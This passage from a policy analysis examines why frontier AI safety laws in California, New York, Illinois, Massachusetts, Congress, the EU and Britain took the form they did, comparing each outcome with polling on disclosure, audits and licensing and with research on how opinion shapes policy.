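The effect of public opinion on Congress also depends on what its members think voters want. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres, with hardly any difference between the parties. If legislators shared that view, they had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for ignoring AI.

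The election may have changed their minds. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending, according to NDTV Profit. The industry's money has not bought reliable allies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, has called for federal guardrails.

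New members' promises on AI don't necessarily cover frontier developers. Valerie Foushee, one of the candidates Public First helped most, said after the election that she would regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency, accountability and technical standards. These would be mandatory safety rules if Congress applied them to the largest models, but they would not require developers to get a licence.

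Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it even if most of their voters support it in polls.

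## What happened to the laws that majorities supported

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, but Congress had not. The state laws require the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. None requires a licence or lets an official refuse permission to release a model. Majorities in polls also support these stronger rules, so public opinion alone must not determine which rules become law.

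### California's veto and the law that followed

About 60% of Californians supported SB 1047 in the two most balanced polls, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they were used for basic tasks. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

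Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

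California's SB 53 sets no required level of safety. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the official analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A company could write a weak framework and comply with it fully.

Legislators also narrowed the bill, which the committee's analysis attributes to "opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. Developers must summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

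Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, but so does SB 53, which he signed. He may have changed his mind because SB 53 required much less of developers. The report by the experts he convened after the veto seems a weaker explanation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the experts recommended third-party audits, which the law left out.

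### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, but the state could have used this standard to challenge a release.

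Governor Kathy Hochul proposed amendments to New York's RAISE Act that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders won some changes before she signed the Act on 19 December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026. They removed the prohibition on unsafe deployment, and the Act no longer includes the annual audits in the original plan. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

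Some of the remaining requirements are routine. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists contents such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

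Illinois brought back audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the bill had votes from both parties and support from safety advocates and industry. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

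### The Massachusetts bill and its poll

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill in July 2026 that would require independent reviews of each leading developer's frontier models at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this would be a first for an American state. Unlike auditors in Illinois, who check whether a company kept its promises, those in Massachusetts might also have to judge how dangerous its models are. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

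Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks, and it would prefer every state to copy Illinois. Its state policy head, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking apart and reassembling the engine.

The MassINC Polling Group published an Anthropic-sponsored poll of Massachusetts voters three days before the Senate was due to debate the bill. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reports that 75% supported the proposed regulation strongly or somewhat. Average support for nine specific rules was 56%. The rules included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation.

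This gap is surprising because someone who supports a bill would normally support most of what is in it. If voters had to tick the rules they liked on a list, many may have left out rules they didn't oppose. Or some may like the idea of regulating AI companies more than any particular way of doing it. GBH's report doesn't include the question wording or the sample size, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The 75% is evidence that voters support audits and safety plans, but not that they support a power to stop a release.

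A committee of House and Senate members has been negotiating over the bill since September, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*. The deadline used to be the end of July, but new rules allow formal votes on such bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

### Whether Congress should override the states

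Preemption is a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have preempted state AI laws for ten years without creating federal rules to replace them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the plan, commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters. In the poll, 59% opposed the ban on state AI laws. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it (Common Sense Media, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025).

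The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senators sided with most of the public, but they were far more united than their voters, so other pressures must also have mattered. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) notes that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the ban. Many state legislators and attorneys general from both parties also wanted to keep their powers.

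President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as arguing that neither the president nor the commission has this power.

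In Congress, the bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan published an outline that changed this to "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would then survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

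The 2025 poll is a poor guide to opinion on the FRONTIER Act because voters were judging a ban that would have left many AI companies with no specific rules. Of those voters, 73% wanted both state and federal governments to regulate AI. Some might accept a strong federal law in place of state ones, while others would want states to be free to go further than the federal law. A pollster could find out by asking voters to choose between a single national standard, a national minimum that states may exceed, and state laws alone.

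### Federal promises in place of federal law

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit their models for a government security review, USA TODAY reported. Companies can decline. In an AI Policy Institute poll about a week later, 22% of likely voters preferred voluntary review, so federal policy on this question matches the minority view.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The audits are much like those Illinois will require, but no court can enforce the accord, and the companies can withdraw at any time.

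Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if every Democrat supported a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. That makes Republican support for the FRONTIER Act valuable, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him.

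The new Congress will also have stricter bills to consider. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes plans for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Voters might well support this, since 86% agreed in June that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Unlike licensing, which is meant to prevent disasters, the bill would give the government power to act after one.

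### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can require them to restrict or recall one.

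The Act is stricter about AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must show that the systems meet the rules before selling them, though in many cases they may do the assessment themselves. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The rules on general-purpose models, which don't require a check before sale, kept their original date.

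Britain has no law that licenses frontier AI developers or imposes safety rules on them. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. In ControlAI's poll, large majorities of British voters supported both a safety regime and licensing, so public opposition is unlikely to be the obstacle.

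### What passed and what didn't

The table compares each proposal with the most relevant poll figure. Where no poll from the state or country closely matches the proposal, the figure comes from a national poll on a similar rule.

| Proposal | Type of rule | Most relevant poll figure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developer's licence | 64% for licences, evaluations and audits together (AIPI) | Never became law |
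| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, liability and a state board | 62% support (joint poll) | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Preemption | 59% opposed (Echelon Insights) | Removed by the Senate, 1 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | 89% nationally for publishing test results (Verasight) | Signed, 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Disclosure and a prohibition on unsafe deployment | 81% nationally for a federal power to block risky systems (Verasight) | Signed, 19 December 2025; prohibition removed, 27 March 2026 |
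| Executive order on model review | Voluntary testing | 22% preferred voluntary review, 65% required review (AIPI) | Signed, 2 June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and annual audits | 89% nationally for independent review (Verasight) | Signed, July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal | Audits and frequent risk reviews | 75% support (MassINC) | Passed by the Senate, July 2026; in negotiation since September |
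| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and emergency suspension | 71% for a bill requiring tests before release (AIPI) | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, with licences below the threshold | 21% or 63% for a temporary ban, depending on the alternative (AIPI) | Introduced September 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | 24% preferred company-led standards (AIPI) | Signed, 29 September 2026 |
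| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure, testing and risk reduction | 59% in Germany and 73% in Spain for effective regulation over free development (YouGov) | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale | Same | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| British frontier AI bill | Binding rules, details unpublished | 87% for a safety regime, 71% for licensing (ControlAI) | No bill by September 2026 |

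Three states and the EU have passed laws requiring disclosure. Only Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits, which California and New York had dropped. No legislature in the table has required a licence or prior approval for frontier models. New York's amendments removed the strictest American limit on release.

Disclosure bills don't always become law either. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users on screen that answers may be inaccurate, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) notes that ChatGPT already displays such a warning.

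### Whether public support explains the pattern

In surveys that asked about several rules, licences and powers to block were 8 to 16 points less popular than the most popular rules. Research on opinion and policy gives some idea of how much that should matter. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed federal policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. It adopted about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority favoured, and about 43% of those that 80% favoured. So each extra point of support went with a rise in the chance of adoption of roughly

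(43 − 30) / (80 − 51) ≈ 0.45 points

At that rate, 8 to 16 percentage points more support would make a rule only 4 to 7 points more likely to pass. Even if the estimate is far too low for AI, the gap in support is too small to explain why disclosure rules have passed four times while licensing has never passed.

Chance could be part of the explanation, because there have been few serious attempts to pass strict rules. If three unrelated proposals each had a 43% chance of passing, all three would fail about 19% of the time (0.57³). Popular policies also often fail in the states. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) examined 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

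Political scientists disagree about whose opinions influence policy. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the preferences of the wealthy and organised interest groups. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals that Gilens and Page had studied. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

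This dispute matters less for AI rules, because richer people supported government tests more than poorer people did in the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey. Rich voters therefore don't seem to be blocking these rules. Gilens and Page also found that business groups had substantial influence of their own, which fits the history of these bills better.

### Why the stronger rules failed

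SB 53 provides the best evidence of industry influence, because the official analysis links specific cuts to opponents' concerns. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the technology trade body CCIA opposed it unless it was amended. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the earlier SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed that bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

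But industry often loses. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which many people saw as favouring AI companies, lost by 98 votes. Companies seem to be better at removing the parts of a bill they dislike most than at defeating the whole bill, and most would want to remove a licensing requirement. When companies disagree, as OpenAI and Anthropic do over Massachusetts, legislators may find it easier to keep a strict provision.

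Governors have made several of the decisive choices. Newsom vetoed 18% of the bills he received in 2024. The legislature can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, which rarely happens, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. The threat of a veto can also weaken a law. It probably did in New York, where legislators had to accept most of Hochul's rewrite or risk having no law. But the power to veto doesn't explain why a governor uses it, since Pritzker had the same power and signed the Illinois audit requirement.

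Fear of falling behind China influences federal policy more than state policy. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Trump's case for overriding state laws relies heavily on the need to win a race with America's rivals. Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message, but he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was at least as concerned about jobs and investment leaving the state. Concern about China doesn't always favour the industry, since both parties in Congress are now trying to restrict the sale of advanced chips there, at the expense of American chipmakers.

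Legal problems are real but don't clearly count against licensing in particular. Hochul argued that compulsory warnings could violate free speech. That objection to disclosure would not apply in the same way to a safety permit. Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits probably encouraged the change, but legislators acted before any court had ruled.

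Administrative difficulty is a stronger reason for avoiding licences. An emergency agency can receive incident reports with a small staff, but an agency that decides whether a model is safe needs specialists and reliable tests. The EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. This argument supports disclosure over prior approval, but it doesn't explain why California dropped audits that would not have begun until 2030.

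Hochul's record suggests that salience matters too. In 2026, when polls showed deep public scepticism about large data centres, she imposed a temporary moratorium on them on her own authority and made it central to her re-election campaign. Less than three weeks after the election, she vetoed the AI warnings that technology groups had lobbied against. Few voters would notice a missing warning, and fewer still the removal of one clause from the RAISE Act, whereas a new data centre is easy to notice. Salience did not guarantee supporters everything they wanted, however, as she had still not decided on a stricter moratorium in late November.

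Industry opposition is probably more effective when voters pay little attention to an issue. A governor who weakens an audit requirement pleases companies that follow every amendment and loses few votes. This would also explain why companies did badly in the Senate vote on the ban on state laws, a proposal that had attracted wide attention and angered state officials.

Supporters of regulation have also asked for less than voters would accept. Andrew Doris is policy director of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors. He told GBH in July that an official should eventually be able to block unsafe behaviour, but that no state bill included such a power. The 2023 licensing framework was never a full bill. Legislators have therefore never voted on licensing, so its failure so far is little evidence of how they would vote.

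State laws may change soon. In November 2026, California published recommendations for new safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and state powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a disclosure bill he withdrew earlier in the year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

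### Support after a law passes

Passing a law can reduce public demand for further laws. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), found that Americans' support for more spending on defence and social programmes tended to fall after spending had risen. People behaved as if they had a preferred level of spending and wanted smaller increases as actual spending approached it.

The same thing could happen with AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If Congress required safety tests, that share would probably fall even if everyone liked the new law. It might fall slowly, because few people will notice duties such as the Illinois audits before they begin in 2028, if they notice them at all. It might also fall only slightly if the law turned out to be weak or a serious accident followed.

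Opponents could present such a fall as a backlash. To find out whether it was one, a pollster would have to ask whether people wanted to repeal the law, keep it or make it stricter.
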